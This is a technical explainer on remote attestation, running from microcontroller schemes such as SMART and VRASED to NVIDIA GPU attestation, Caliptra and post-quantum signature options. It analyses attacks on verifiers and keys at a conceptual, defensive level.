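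APEX does not protect against bugs in the code it runs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that an attacker can hijack the program's *control flow*, the order in which it executes its instructions, for example by sending input that overwrites a return address. Control-flow attestation makes this detectable by recording the destination of every jump, call and return, and authenticating the record together with the code. The verifier can then see which path the program took. Early schemes reduced the record to a single hash, but the verifier then had to know the hash of every valid path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the program. Full logs avoid this problem but can quickly fill a small chip's memory. Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations*, shorten the logs by up to 90.1%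 by leaving out repeated parts of addresses and giving common values shorter codes. The reduction reaches 99.7% when this is combined with an earlier method that replaces common sequences of jumps with short symbols. Recording the path in hardware can also require too much logic and memory for the smallest chips. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimate that the least demanding such design they examined would roughly double the MSP430's logic and need 150 KB of memory, more than twice what the chip can address. Tiny-CFA avoids most of this overhead by adding the logging instructions to the program itself and using APEX to prove that they ran.

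## What the protocols assume about the verifier

Every design from SMART to APEX protects an honest verifier from a compromised device. In *Remote Attestation for Low-End Embedded Devices*, Brasser, Rasmussen and colleagues (2016) pointed out that earlier work had avoided the opposite case, an honest device facing a malicious verifier. Their paper considers attackers who pose as the verifier, flood the device with requests or replay old ones. The genuine verifier could do more damage than these attackers because it holds the same key as the device.

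### Keeping K secret and reporting honestly

VRASED's security game doesn't include a dishonest verifier, so the security theorem doesn't cover one. If an employee of the utility copied the shared key K, they could use a laptop to compute a valid tag for any program, even though all ten hardware rules still held on the meter.

The damage would also be permanent unless the utility replaced the chips, because VRASED keeps K in read-only memory. A thief who stole the utility's key database could impersonate every meter listed in it. A dishonest verifier can also report that a healthy meter failed, without forging a tag. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because either key holder could have made any given tag.

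Newer designs make the same assumption. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the verifier, although it was designed to address weaknesses in verifiers. A verifier for cloud servers has to read reports and certificates in many formats, some of them from hostile machines. OpenSSL, one of the libraries that verifiers use for this, has had certificate-parsing flaws that could let an attacker run code on the machine running it. TrustMee runs the code for each type of machine in a separate sandbox, so that a flaw in one can't affect the rest.

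VRASED's verifier has much less to read, since the reply is a 32-byte tag. But a break-in would do more damage than on a server that checks signatures, which needs only the devices' public keys. The verifier holds the MAC keys, and an attacker who stole them could forge every device's answer.

### Knowing what the memory should contain

SMART's verifier recomputes the tag from the expected content, so the result depends on the utility's copy of the meter program. Healthy meters fail if that copy is out of date, and infected meters pass if someone tampered with the program before the utility copied it.

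A verifier that doesn't know which release a meter is running can compute a tag for each release and look for one that matches the meter's. This works only for memory whose possible contents the verifier can list. Working memory changes constantly, so the verifier usually can't predict its contents.

The expected content normally comes from the manufacturer, whom the verifier has to trust. Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues trust the manufacturer in *SCRAPS*, even though they designed their scheme for people who distrust each other. They argue that otherwise every owner would have to analyse all the hardware and software in every device, which is highly impractical.

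### Choosing challenges that malware cannot predict

If the utility used the date as its daily challenge, malware on the meter could obtain a valid tag a day early, because any software there can call VRASED's basic routine with any challenge. On 1 March, the malware could restore the original program for half a second, run the routine with 2 March as the challenge, save the tag and reinstall itself. The next day it would answer the utility's request with the saved tag.

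A date that never repeats prevents replay of old answers but not this attack, and a simple counter would have the same weakness. A challenge that is new but predictable is safe only if the device also checks who sent the request. VRASED's definition of security wouldn't count this attack as a success, because the region did contain the right program when the routine ran, so only the random challenge rules it out.

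### Acting on the result

Attestation does not remove malware, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues expect the verifier to reset the device, restore earlier software or take other measures. Malware can also keep the device from answering, so the verifier has to treat silence as a warning, even though a broken radio link can also cause it.

A good result also becomes less informative with time. Petzi and colleagues give it a score that depends on its age, t:

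- The score is 1 until a time Tmin, the shortest time in which they assume an attacker could compromise the device.
- It then falls according to a function that the manufacturer chooses.
- It is 0 after a time Texp.

In one of their examples, Tmin is 100, Texp is 160, and the score between them is 2 − 0.01t, so a result of age 130 scores 0.7. To use the score, the verifier must decide how old a result it will accept. But Tmin is hard to justify, because malware written to exploit a particular security hole might need only a fraction of a second to do so.

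### Why the device has to check requests

Measuring 4 KB takes VRASED 0.45 seconds, and the meter can do nothing else during that time. Three requests a second would keep it permanently busy, and in the basic version anyone who can reach the meter over the network can send them. In SMART's basic protocol, the request can also include an address for the device to jump to after the measurement, so a stranger could choose that address.

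Requests that name the region to measure also threaten privacy. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues call authentication paramount in this case, since a request can name any memory. They don't describe an attack, but anyone who holds K could use a simple one. A single byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can request a measurement of one byte, compute the tag for each value, and see which matches the reply. At roughly 50 milliseconds per request, reading 4 KB this way would take three to four minutes.

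Authentication stops strangers from using attestation to read private data, but it does not stop the verifier. For example, a utility that could choose which memory region to attest could read any private data on a meter. Fixing the region in the attestation routine prevents this.

Malware could use a similar method to steal K if the routine accepted any region and left the region's boundaries out of the tag. It would have the routine measure one byte of K, then a byte of ordinary memory set to each of the 256 possible values, always with the same challenge. The matching tag would reveal the byte of K. Including the boundaries in the tag, as SMART does and VRASED can, blocks this comparison.

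### Checking requests with a clock

The paper by Brasser and colleagues extended SMART into a design that later work calls SMART+. It adds a clock that software can't change. When a request arrives, the routine in ROM follows three steps, as Carpent and colleagues describe:

1. It uses the clock to check that the request is recent.
2. It checks that the request came from the verifier.
3. It measures the memory only if both checks succeed.

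*HYDRA* (2017), a design for larger devices that uses the verified microkernel seL4, specifies that a request contains the time T, the process to measure, its memory range, and a MAC over the whole request. The device checks T before it does any cryptography because comparing two times takes almost no computation. This lets it reject old requests quickly, but an attacker can put the current time on a forged request, and the device then has to check the MAC.

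If requests carry timestamps, the verifier has to keep its clock close to the device's, or the device will reject genuine requests. A counter avoids this, but *HYDRA* notes that a counter cannot detect delays. An attacker could hold back Monday's request and deliver it on Thursday, and the device would accept it if no later request had arrived first.

### VRASED's optional check

VRASED uses a counter. The verifier sends the challenge together with a token, HMAC(K, Chal). Ordinary software on the device copies both to fixed addresses and calls the routine, which works as follows:

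1. It compares the challenge with the last one it accepted, and stops if the new challenge isn't larger.
2. It computes HMAC(K, Chal) itself.
3. It compares the result with the token, and stops if they differ.
4. It computes HMAC(K, token) and uses this as the one-time key for the measurement.
5. It computes the tag of the attested region under that key.
6. It stores the challenge as the new counter value.

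The counter has to survive a power cut, so it is in flash memory, in a region called CTR. Two more hardware rules stop other software and DMA from changing it:

G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ Wen ∧ (Daddr ∈ CTR) → reset }

G { DMAen ∧ (DMAaddr ∈ CTR) → reset }

The designers also relaxed the write rule so that the routine can update the counter. In the preprint, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe request authentication as formally verified, but in the published paper they mention verification only for the modified hardware modules.

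Rejecting a forged request still takes time. At VRASED's speed, computing HMAC(K, Chal) should take about 28 milliseconds, a sixteenth of the time it takes to measure 4 KB. An attacker would therefore have to send about 36 forged requests a second, instead of three, to keep the meter busy.

The verifier has to manage the counter carefully. If the utility restored its server from an old backup, the meter would reject the server's requests until the server's counter caught up. If the server ever sent the largest possible challenge, the meter would reject every later request, and no software could reset the meter's counter.

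The rule that challenges must increase also prevents them from being completely random. They are completely random in the security game, so the published theorem doesn't directly cover this version. The verifier could use the leading bytes of the challenge as a counter and fill the rest at random, which would satisfy the rule and keep the challenge unpredictable.

This matters because Bognar and colleagues found a timing leak in step 3. Malware that worked out a valid token from the timing could run the routine early with a future challenge, as in the date example. Random bytes would prevent this even if the comparison leaked.

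ERASMUS avoids most of the problem of false requests, because they only make the device send its stored records. Carpent and colleagues require authenticated requests again in a variant that also takes a new measurement on demand.

### A request token that is also a key

VRASED's two code listings use the same value for different purposes.

| | Basic version | With request authentication |
|---|---|---|
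| Sent in the request | Chal | Chal and HMAC(K, Chal) |
| Key for the measurement | HMAC(K, Chal) | HMAC(K, HMAC(K, Chal)) |

The basic version's secret one-time key is the token that the other version sends openly, so the two versions must not share K. Each version avoids this problem on its own. This is an inference from the code, not a reported attack.

For example, suppose a utility's older meters run the basic routine, and the utility updates its server to send tokens to all its meters. Malware on an older meter could use the HMAC(K, Chal) in the request to compute the correct tag over a clean copy of the program. It could do this without calling the routine, and the hardware rules would not stop it.

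The paper's text refers to HKDF, a standard key derivation function, but both listings call HMAC once instead. Full HKDF would give a different value, so an implementation that followed the text exactly would not have this problem. A simpler remedy is to prefix the challenge with a different fixed label for each purpose, so that a token can never equal a measurement key.

### How K reaches both sides

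El Defrawy and colleagues assume that the device and the verifier already share K, and leave the loading procedure open. They mention two possibilities:

- The manufacturer writes K into the chip at the factory, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- An authorised party, such as the verifier, can replace K but not read it, using a special authenticated channel.

Writing K at the factory is simpler than making it replaceable, but the manufacturer then knows every key and has to deliver each one secretly to the right verifier. Each chip also needs memory that the manufacturer can write individually, because ordinary ROM is part of the chip's layout and so is the same on every copy. A replaceable key lets a new owner shut out the old one, but the device needs another secret or a public key to recognise who is authorised to replace it. El Defrawy and colleagues leave that to future work.

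If all the meters shared one K, extracting it from a single meter would compromise the others. Separate keys avoid this, but a utility with a million meters would then have to store a million secrets. It can instead store one master key and compute each meter's key when needed:

Kᵢ = HMAC(K_master, IDᵢ),

where IDᵢ is the meter's serial number. A thief who extracts one Kᵢ learns nothing useful about the others, but anyone who gets the master key can compute them all. The utility could keep the master key in a dedicated security module, which is easier to protect than a large database.

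### Several parties that want to check one device

The protocols described so far combine several jobs in one verifier. RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, separates them. It calls the prover the Attester. The Verifier judges the Attester's evidence, and a Relying Party decides how to act on the verdict. A Reference Value Provider supplies the expected measurements, and an Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device. The Verifier and the Relying Party each apply rules set by their respective owners.

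Besides the device, only the Verifier needs the shared key K. When several parties want to check a device, there are three ways to arrange the keys.

| | Every party holds K | Each party has its own key | One Verifier reports to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can forge the device's answer | Any party, to all the others | Each party, only to itself | The Verifier, to everyone |
| Secrets on the device | One key | One key per party | One key |
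| Adding a party later | Give it K | Load or derive another key | Set up a channel between it and the Verifier |

Giving everyone K suits only parties that trust each other completely. They would also have to share VRASED's counter, because otherwise a request from one party could make another's request look old.

Giving each party its own key solves both problems. In VRASED's format, each extra party would need 64 bytes of protected memory for the key and 32 bytes for a counter. The device could collect all the challenges, hash its memory once, and use each party's key to compute a short MAC over the hash and that party's challenge. This would change the routine, so VRASED's proof would no longer apply as it stands. Whoever loads the keys also has to be trustworthy, because they could keep copies.

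A single Verifier keeps the device simple, but the other parties have to trust its reports. Splitting K among several parties, so that they can compute a tag only by working together, would spread that trust, but every check would then require all of them.

The reports themselves can use shared keys. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a health sensor that must check whether a phone is free of malware before sending it readings. The sensor can't do public-key cryptography and can communicate only with the phone, but it shares a key with an online Verifier.

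1. The sensor encrypts a random number and the phone's identity under that key, and hands the message to the phone.
2. The phone adds its measurements, signs the result and sends it to the Verifier.
3. The Verifier checks the signature, the identity and the measurements. It encrypts its verdict for the sensor, together with the random number.
4. The phone passes the verdict on. The sensor decrypts it and checks the random number and the identity.

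The phone cannot alter the verdict because it does not have the sensor's key. The sensor's part of the protocol fits in about 6 KB of code. Moustafa and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks, but they assume that the attacker can't compromise the Verifier. Their phone uses public-key signatures, but a device that shared K with the Verifier could send a MAC instead.

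Each such verdict is useful to only one Relying Party. TrustMee's Verifier signs its verdict, so anyone with the Verifier's public key can check it. The verdict also includes a hash of the code that examined the evidence, which lets a Relying Party reject a verdict reached with code it doesn't trust.

### Designs that trust the verifier less

SCRAPS replaces the verifier with a program on a shared ledger, and many computers run the program and check the results. Petzi and colleagues give the example of air-quality sensors that citizens install at home and research institutes rely on. A citizen might fake readings to get paid, and the institutes don't trust each other.

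Everyone can read the ledger, so the program can't keep a secret key. Each sensor therefore signs its measurement with a private key, and the manufacturer publishes the expected measurement on the ledger. The program can't draw a secret random number either, so it uses the hash of the newest block (the latest group of entries on the ledger) as the challenge. A sensor can show only that it made the measurement after that block appeared.

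In return, one measurement serves every institute, and the record stays available for later checks. On an 8-bit chip with a maximum speed of 20 MHz, measuring the memory took 34.5 seconds, and preparing the signed message took another 5.6 seconds. On a 150 MHz Arm chip, the times were 1.75 and 0.36 seconds. Signing was therefore practical even on a very slow chip, although Petzi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too demanding for the most limited devices. Users still have to trust the manufacturer and enough of the computers that run the ledger. In *PROVE*, Dushku, Rabbani and colleagues also aim for attestation that the public can verify.

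*ESAU* uses an ordinary cloud server as the verifier and assumes it is *honest but curious*, meaning that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets. The owner and the devices share secrets that the server never receives. In each attestation, the device hashes its measurement together with a random number from the owner. The owner can recompute this hash to check whether the server has misreported the device's state.

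The scheme protects the measurement with a keyed hash, but it also relies on public-key cryptography for certificates, an elliptic-curve key exchange and an encrypted web connection between owner and server. Every device also needs a TPM, in hardware or software. One attestation took about 0.53 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer far more powerful than an MSP430, and the TPM accounted for nearly all of that time.

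*ESAU* also shows a risk of deriving keys from a password. The owner remembers one master password, and the password for device i is

pwdᵢ = H(master password ‖ uidᵢ),

where uidᵢ is the device's identity. During attestation the server receives H(kᵢ ‖ pwdᵢ), and it already knows kᵢ and uidᵢ. A curious server could therefore guess master passwords, compute this hash for each guess and look for a match, without contacting the device. The security proof treats the hash as a random function, but that does not help if the master password is easy to guess. A random 256-bit master key would prevent the attack, though nobody could be expected to remember it.

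### A chip with four checkers

Suppose the maker of an AI accelerator, its owner, a regulator and a foreign government all want to check what software the accelerator holds. In RFC 9334's terms, the accelerator is the Attester, the maker is the Endorser, and all four interested parties are Relying Parties. The maker also provides reference values for the firmware, and the owner provides them for its own programs. The four parties have to agree on who acts as Verifier.

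Giving all four parties the same K would defeat the purpose of attestation. The owner, which has the most reason to hide something from the regulator, could use K to answer the regulator's challenges itself. Each government could also forge the evidence it presents to the other.

If the regulator were the only Verifier, the owner could not forge answers, but the foreign government would learn only what the regulator chose to report. A jointly run Verifier would help if both governments could inspect its software and hardware, though they would then have to protect K together.

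Separate keys are the best symmetric arrangement for this case. The owner can forge answers only under its own key, so it can't deceive either government. But if the maker loads the keys, or derives them from a master key, it can forge answers to all four parties, and the regulator's government might be able to compel it to do so. The foreign government could instead load its own key when the chip is delivered, into a memory slot that accepts one key and never reveals it. That government would still have to trust the maker's hardware to protect the slot.

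Loading keys at delivery also works only if the foreign government is known by then. If another government joined an agreement later, either every installed chip would need a new key or an existing Verifier would have to report to the new government. With signatures, the new government would need only the public keys and a reason to trust them.

The four parties would also have to limit what each can request. A checker that could choose the measured region could read the owner's data byte by byte, possibly including model weights. A checker that could send unlimited requests could slow the chip down. Authenticating requests does not prevent either abuse, because the requests would be genuine. The routine would have to fix the permitted regions and limit how often each party can send requests.

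## How AI accelerators attest today, and what a quantum computer would break

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs attest with elliptic-curve signatures. Each chip has its own key pair, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the public key. SMART and VRASED use a shared key because of the resources signatures require, but a GPU with several built-in security processors has enough. The main reason to consider a symmetric design for accelerators is that a quantum computer could forge the signatures.

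GPU attestation is part of *confidential computing*, which hides a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the server. The customer works in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts. Before the customer sends data to a GPU, the GPU must show that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation.

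### An H100 from power-on to accepted report

Three small processors inside the GPU handle security.

| Processor | Main role |
|---|---|
| FSP (Foundation Security Processor) | Starts first, from its own ROM, and checks the firmware that follows |
| GSP (GPU System Processor) | Manages the GPU and communicates with the driver |
| SEC2 (Secure Processor) | Decrypts and checks incoming data and commands, and wipes memory |

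The driver is the software on the server that controls the GPU. In a confidential virtual machine, start-up and attestation go roughly as follows.

1. A separate security chip on the circuit board, if there is one, checks FSP's firmware. FSP's boot ROM checks it again.
2. The driver tells FSP where to find the first firmware for GSP. The message includes a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. FSP checks the signature and starts the firmware.
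3. This firmware checks and loads GSP's main program.
4. The GPU combines a secret from its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key pair. It signs the public half with its device identity key, which NVIDIA burned into the fuses at the factory.
5. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and use it to derive the keys that protect traffic between them.
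6. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificates, checks them, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked.
7. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. The GPU returns a report containing up to 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key.
8. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for this version of the firmware and compares them with the report.
9. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and it starts accepting programs.

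In the Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the RSA check. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so anyone could sign firmware with their own key unless FSP also compared the key with a value that an attacker can't change. FSP presumably does this, but the documentation doesn't describe it.

The chain has five certificates: NVIDIA's root certificate, one for the GPU model, one that NVIDIA uses when it provisions chips, one for the device identity key, and one for the attestation key. Each certificate is used to verify the next. The driver supplies the root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

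The driver, the GPU and the verifier communicate using the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), an industry standard that lets components inside a computer identify themselves, report measurements and set up encrypted sessions. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its verifier, the GPU's attestation report is a standard SPDM 1.1 measurement response.

### What the report covers and who checks it

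VRASED's routine rereads the attested region for every challenge. The H100 instead collects hashes of its firmware and of selected settings, and signs them when a verifier sends a challenge. The challenge therefore shows that the report is new, but not that the GPU has just measured its firmware again. Reading all 80 GB of the GPU's memory would be impractical, and no one could predict most of the contents.

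The measurements also leave out the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that attestation still succeeded after they modified the driver. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The customer has to check the driver separately, as part of the virtual machine's attestation.

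NVIDIA certifies the chips and publishes the reference values, and it can also act as the verifier. Customers can run NVIDIA's verification program in their own virtual machine or send the evidence to a service that NVIDIA hosts. Intel's verifier covers both the CPU and the GPU, but it checks only the Intel CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service.

Many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no access to the manufacturer's attestation, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They propose identifying a GPU by small differences in how quickly its parts reach different regions of memory. This can suggest that a tenant still has the same physical GPU as before, but it doesn't reveal what firmware the GPU runs.

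### What outsiders have reconstructed

NVIDIA has published the source code of some of its drivers and verification tools, but not the GPU's firmware or detailed specifications. Most of what is publicly known about how the parts work together comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They added logging to the open drivers, intercepted calls from the closed software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

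The researchers could not establish which processor signs the report. NVIDIA staff said in a 2023 talk that FSP handles attestation, while the patents assign it to SEC2 and give SEC2 sole access to the device identity key. In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer said instead that the signing code is in a partition of GSP. The researchers argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the whole GPU, but anyone adding a VRASED-style key would need to know which processor would hold it and what else runs there.

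The sources also differ on SEC2's role in start-up. According to the Linux documentation, SEC2 is not involved on Hopper or Blackwell. The researchers infer from the driver code that SEC2 can start GSP on Blackwell. Both could be true if Blackwell chips support more than one start-up sequence.

The researchers also tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the server's owner. They read all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's 16 MB register space, with confidential computing off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of these registers do, or whether leaving them visible is safe.

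Similarly, a matching hash shows only that the GPU loaded firmware that NVIDIA approved. Outsiders can't inspect the source code to find out what that firmware does, whereas VRASED's verifier could read the program it was checking.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra is a security block that chip makers can build into their processors. Its hardware design and firmware are public. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists data-center GPUs among the intended chips.

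Caliptra gets its keys from a method called *DICE* (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, developed. The chip starts with one secret and derives a new one at each stage of start-up, mixing in a hash of the program that will run next. In simplified form, with UDS as the unique device secret in the fuses, the stages are:

S₁ = HMAC(UDS, fixed label)

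S₂ = HMAC(S₁, random value chosen by the owner)

S₃ = HMAC(S₂, H(first firmware) ‖ security state)

S₄ = HMAC(S₃, H(runtime firmware))

The security state records, for example, whether someone has unlocked the chip for debugging. Each program receives only the secret meant for it. The runtime firmware gets S₄ and can't compute S₃ or the UDS from it. If an attacker changes one byte of the runtime firmware, S₄ changes completely.

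At each stage, Caliptra also derives a signing key from the secret and certifies the new key with the previous stage's key. The certificates for the last two stages include the firmware hashes. The H100 seems to follow the same principle, since its attestation key depends on a fused secret and on the firmware's measurements.

The owner's random value protects against someone who copied the UDS before delivery, for example at the factory. Once the owner has burned the value into the fuses and registered the resulting key, the copied UDS is no longer enough to imitate the chip.

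CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra 2.1 derives two key pairs at each stage, one for the elliptic curve P-384 and one for ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The main specification describes each certificate as carrying both signatures, but the ROM specification describes two separate certificates, one for each scheme. If the certificates are separate, a verifier must require the ML-DSA ones, because if it accepts either kind, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge the elliptic-curve ones.

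CHIPS Alliance released the Caliptra 2.1 hardware design in October 2025, according to ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance*. Chip makers still have to build the design into a product and manufacture it. Saarinen cites a 2024 AMD post about integrating Caliptra into its product line, but the post does not show that an AMD accelerator with version 2.1 is on sale.

### What a quantum computer could forge

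The security of elliptic-curve and RSA signatures depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve at realistic key sizes. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer solve them. An attacker with such a computer could take a public key, which anyone can read in a certificate, compute the private key from it, and forge signatures indistinguishable from genuine ones.

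The table lists the parts of GPU attestation that depend on such cryptography.

| Step | What protects it now | What an attacker who broke it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Loading GSP's firmware | RSA-3072 signature | Start their own firmware on the GPU |
| NVIDIA's root and intermediate certificates | Elliptic-curve signatures | Issue certificates for GPUs that don't exist |
| Device identity key | Elliptic-curve signature | Certify a false attestation key for one real GPU |
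| Attestation key | Elliptic-curve signature | Sign false measurements for one GPU |
| Reference values | NVIDIA's public-key signature | Make malicious firmware appear on the approved list |
| Revocation answers | NVIDIA's public-key signature | Hide the fact that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate |
| Session between driver and GPU | Diffie-Hellman exchange | Read recorded traffic, including data and model weights |
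| Attestation of the virtual machine | Elliptic-curve signature | Pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one |

The root key would be the most valuable target, because one successful computation would let the attacker imitate every GPU that relies on that key, without physical access to any of them. A program on a laptop could answer the verifier's challenge with a valid certificate chain and whatever measurements the verifier expected. If a regulator relied on these reports, a data center could send the expected ones while its GPUs ran something else.

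Forging a firmware signature would be less useful by itself. The malicious firmware would start, but a correct report would reveal that its hash differs from the genuine firmware's. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to falsify the report or the reference values.

The risks also arise at different times. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. A forged attestation report is useful only if the verifier still accepts that type of signature when it receives the report, so a quantum computer built in 2036 would not affect a check made in 2026. Reports kept as evidence are the exception. If two governments stored signed reports to settle later disputes, either could eventually claim that the other had forged them, unless a trusted record showed that the reports were older than the quantum computer.

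### When this could happen

Estimates of the hardware needed have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week. In March 2026 researchers at Google estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and a matter of minutes.

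These figures assume error rates that engineers would have to maintain across the whole machine, and no computer of that size exists. NVIDIA's keys are also larger than the ones in the estimates, but this would delay an attack only slightly if hardware kept improving. An earlier, less efficient design for attacking elliptic curves needed 2,330 error-corrected qubits, each made of many physical ones, for a 256-bit curve and 3,484 for a 384-bit curve, an increase of about half.

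Governments have set deadlines without waiting for the machine.

| Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US National Security Agency, for national security systems | New purchases to support post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027, with exceptions; firmware signing to use only these by 2030 |
| US standards agency NIST (draft of November 2024) | Weaker RSA and elliptic-curve keys deprecated after 2030; all of them disallowed after 2035 |
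| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Highest-priority systems moved by 2031, all systems by 2035 |
| European Union roadmap | High-risk systems moved by the end of 2030 |

P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA fall under NIST's later date, 2035. A GPU bought in 2026 may well be out of service by then, but one that a national security agency buys in 2027 could already need post-quantum support.

Chips already in use will be difficult to convert to post-quantum signatures. Updated firmware might derive an ML-DSA key from the secret in the fuses, and NVIDIA could certify that key while elliptic-curve signatures can still be trusted. But an update can't change the boot ROM. If the ROM accepts only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker who can forge them can still replace the first firmware to run.

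### Why HMAC survives

Shor's algorithm exploits the mathematical relationship between a public key and its private key. HMAC has no public key, and nobody has found any comparable structure in SHA-256. The best known quantum attack is a search for the key K. An attacker who has one challenge, the measured content and the resulting tag can test a candidate key by computing a tag with it and comparing that tag to the real one.

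An ordinary computer would have to try about half of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one item among N in about (π/4)√N steps. For a 256-bit key that is roughly

(π/4) × 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps.

At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 10²² years. A quantum computer would probably run far fewer steps per second, since each step has to compute an entire HMAC without errors. A million quantum computers working together would finish only a thousand times sooner, because the steps of the search have to run in sequence. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list substantially faster than Grover's, so a better attack would need a weakness in HMAC or SHA-256.

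The same reasoning applies to the symmetric parts of today's GPU attestation. Its SHA-384 hashes would remain secure, and so would the 256-bit keys that encrypt traffic, unless someone could derive those keys from the Diffie-Hellman exchange that produced them.

That condition also matters for VRASED's shared key, K. If the manufacturer sent K to the verifier over a connection protected by an elliptic-curve exchange, an attacker could record the message now and recover K later with a quantum computer. To benefit from HMAC's resistance to quantum attacks, the two sides have to deliver K in person or protect it with post-quantum encryption. K must also be random, not derived from a password.

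The NSA's requirements permit SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general use but not SHA-256, so a VRASED-style design for national security systems would need HMAC-SHA384. HMAC-SHA384 tags are 48 bytes long, compared with 32 for HMAC-SHA256.

### Post-quantum signatures

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, is the most direct replacement for elliptic-curve signatures. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems. The device still has a private key and everyone else has the matching public key, so the certificates and the division of roles can stay as they are.

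ML-DSA's drawback is size. In the ROM specification, a P-384 public key and signature take 96 bytes each. ML-DSA-87 needs 2,592 bytes for the public key and 4,627 for the signature. For a GPU with five certificates and one signed report, the keys and signatures would grow from about 1 KB to about 41 KB.

This would fill most of an MSP430's address space, but it hardly matters in a data center. CC Summit (2026) lists a talk on how NVIDIA is extending attestation to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. If every GPU in the rack sent its complete chain, the keys and signatures would total about 3 MB. Speed isn't an obstacle either, because the signature circuit in Caliptra 2.1 takes 26 to 61 microseconds per ML-DSA operation in a version designed for a 5-nanometre process at 600 MHz.

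A newer scheme brings new implementation mistakes. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) attacked Caliptra's ML-DSA hardware by measuring its power consumption, and CHIPS Alliance added countermeasures against such attacks in Caliptra 2.1. HMAC circuits can also leak secrets through power consumption, but engineers have had much longer to study them.

*LMS* is a signature scheme built entirely from a hash function. Its security is easier to trust because it needs no new mathematical assumption. The signer prepares a large set of one-time keys and combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, which becomes the public key. Each signature uses up one of the one-time keys and includes the hashes that connect that key to the public key. In Caliptra's version, a public key takes 48 bytes and a signature 1,620 bytes.

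The signature format in the ROM specification reserves 360 bytes for those connecting hashes, at 24 bytes each. That makes 15 levels, so one public key supports 2¹⁵, or 32,768, signatures. The signer must never use a one-time key twice, because two signatures from the same key could allow a forgery.

These restrictions suit a manufacturer that signs a few dozen firmware releases on a well-guarded machine, but not a GPU that signs attestation reports. At one report an hour, the GPU would run out of keys in less than four years, and it would need a reliable record of used keys that survived every power cut. Caliptra therefore offers LMS as an alternative to ML-DSA for checking firmware, but not for its own identity.

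### Pre-shared keys in SPDM

SPDM already includes a symmetric option. Since version 1.1, two sides that hold the same secret have been able to open a session without certificates:

1. The verifier sends a random value and a hint that tells the device which key to use.
2. The device replies with a random value of its own. Both sides derive session keys from the shared key and the messages so far, and the device adds an HMAC over the exchange.
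3. The verifier checks this HMAC and returns one of its own.
4. Within the session, the verifier asks for the device's measurements. The device needn't sign them, because the session keys protect them.

With SHA-384, each HMAC is 48 bytes long. The exchange authenticates whoever holds the key, but the measurements can be trusted only as far as the firmware that reports them. If ordinary GPU firmware could read the key, malware that took over the firmware could open an authenticated session and report false hashes.

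The option would also let someone who later steals the pre-shared key decrypt recordings of old sessions. The current Diffie-Hellman exchange protects those recordings even if a long-term key is stolen, because the GPU and the driver create a temporary secret for each session. A post-quantum key exchange such as ML-KEM, which Caliptra 2.1 also supports, would keep that protection.

NVIDIA does not appear to offer pre-shared keys on its accelerators. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes only the Diffie-Hellman exchange. NVIDIA's list of the SPDM commands that its network chips accept (NVIDIA, 2025) includes no pre-shared-key command and gives P-384 as the signature algorithm.

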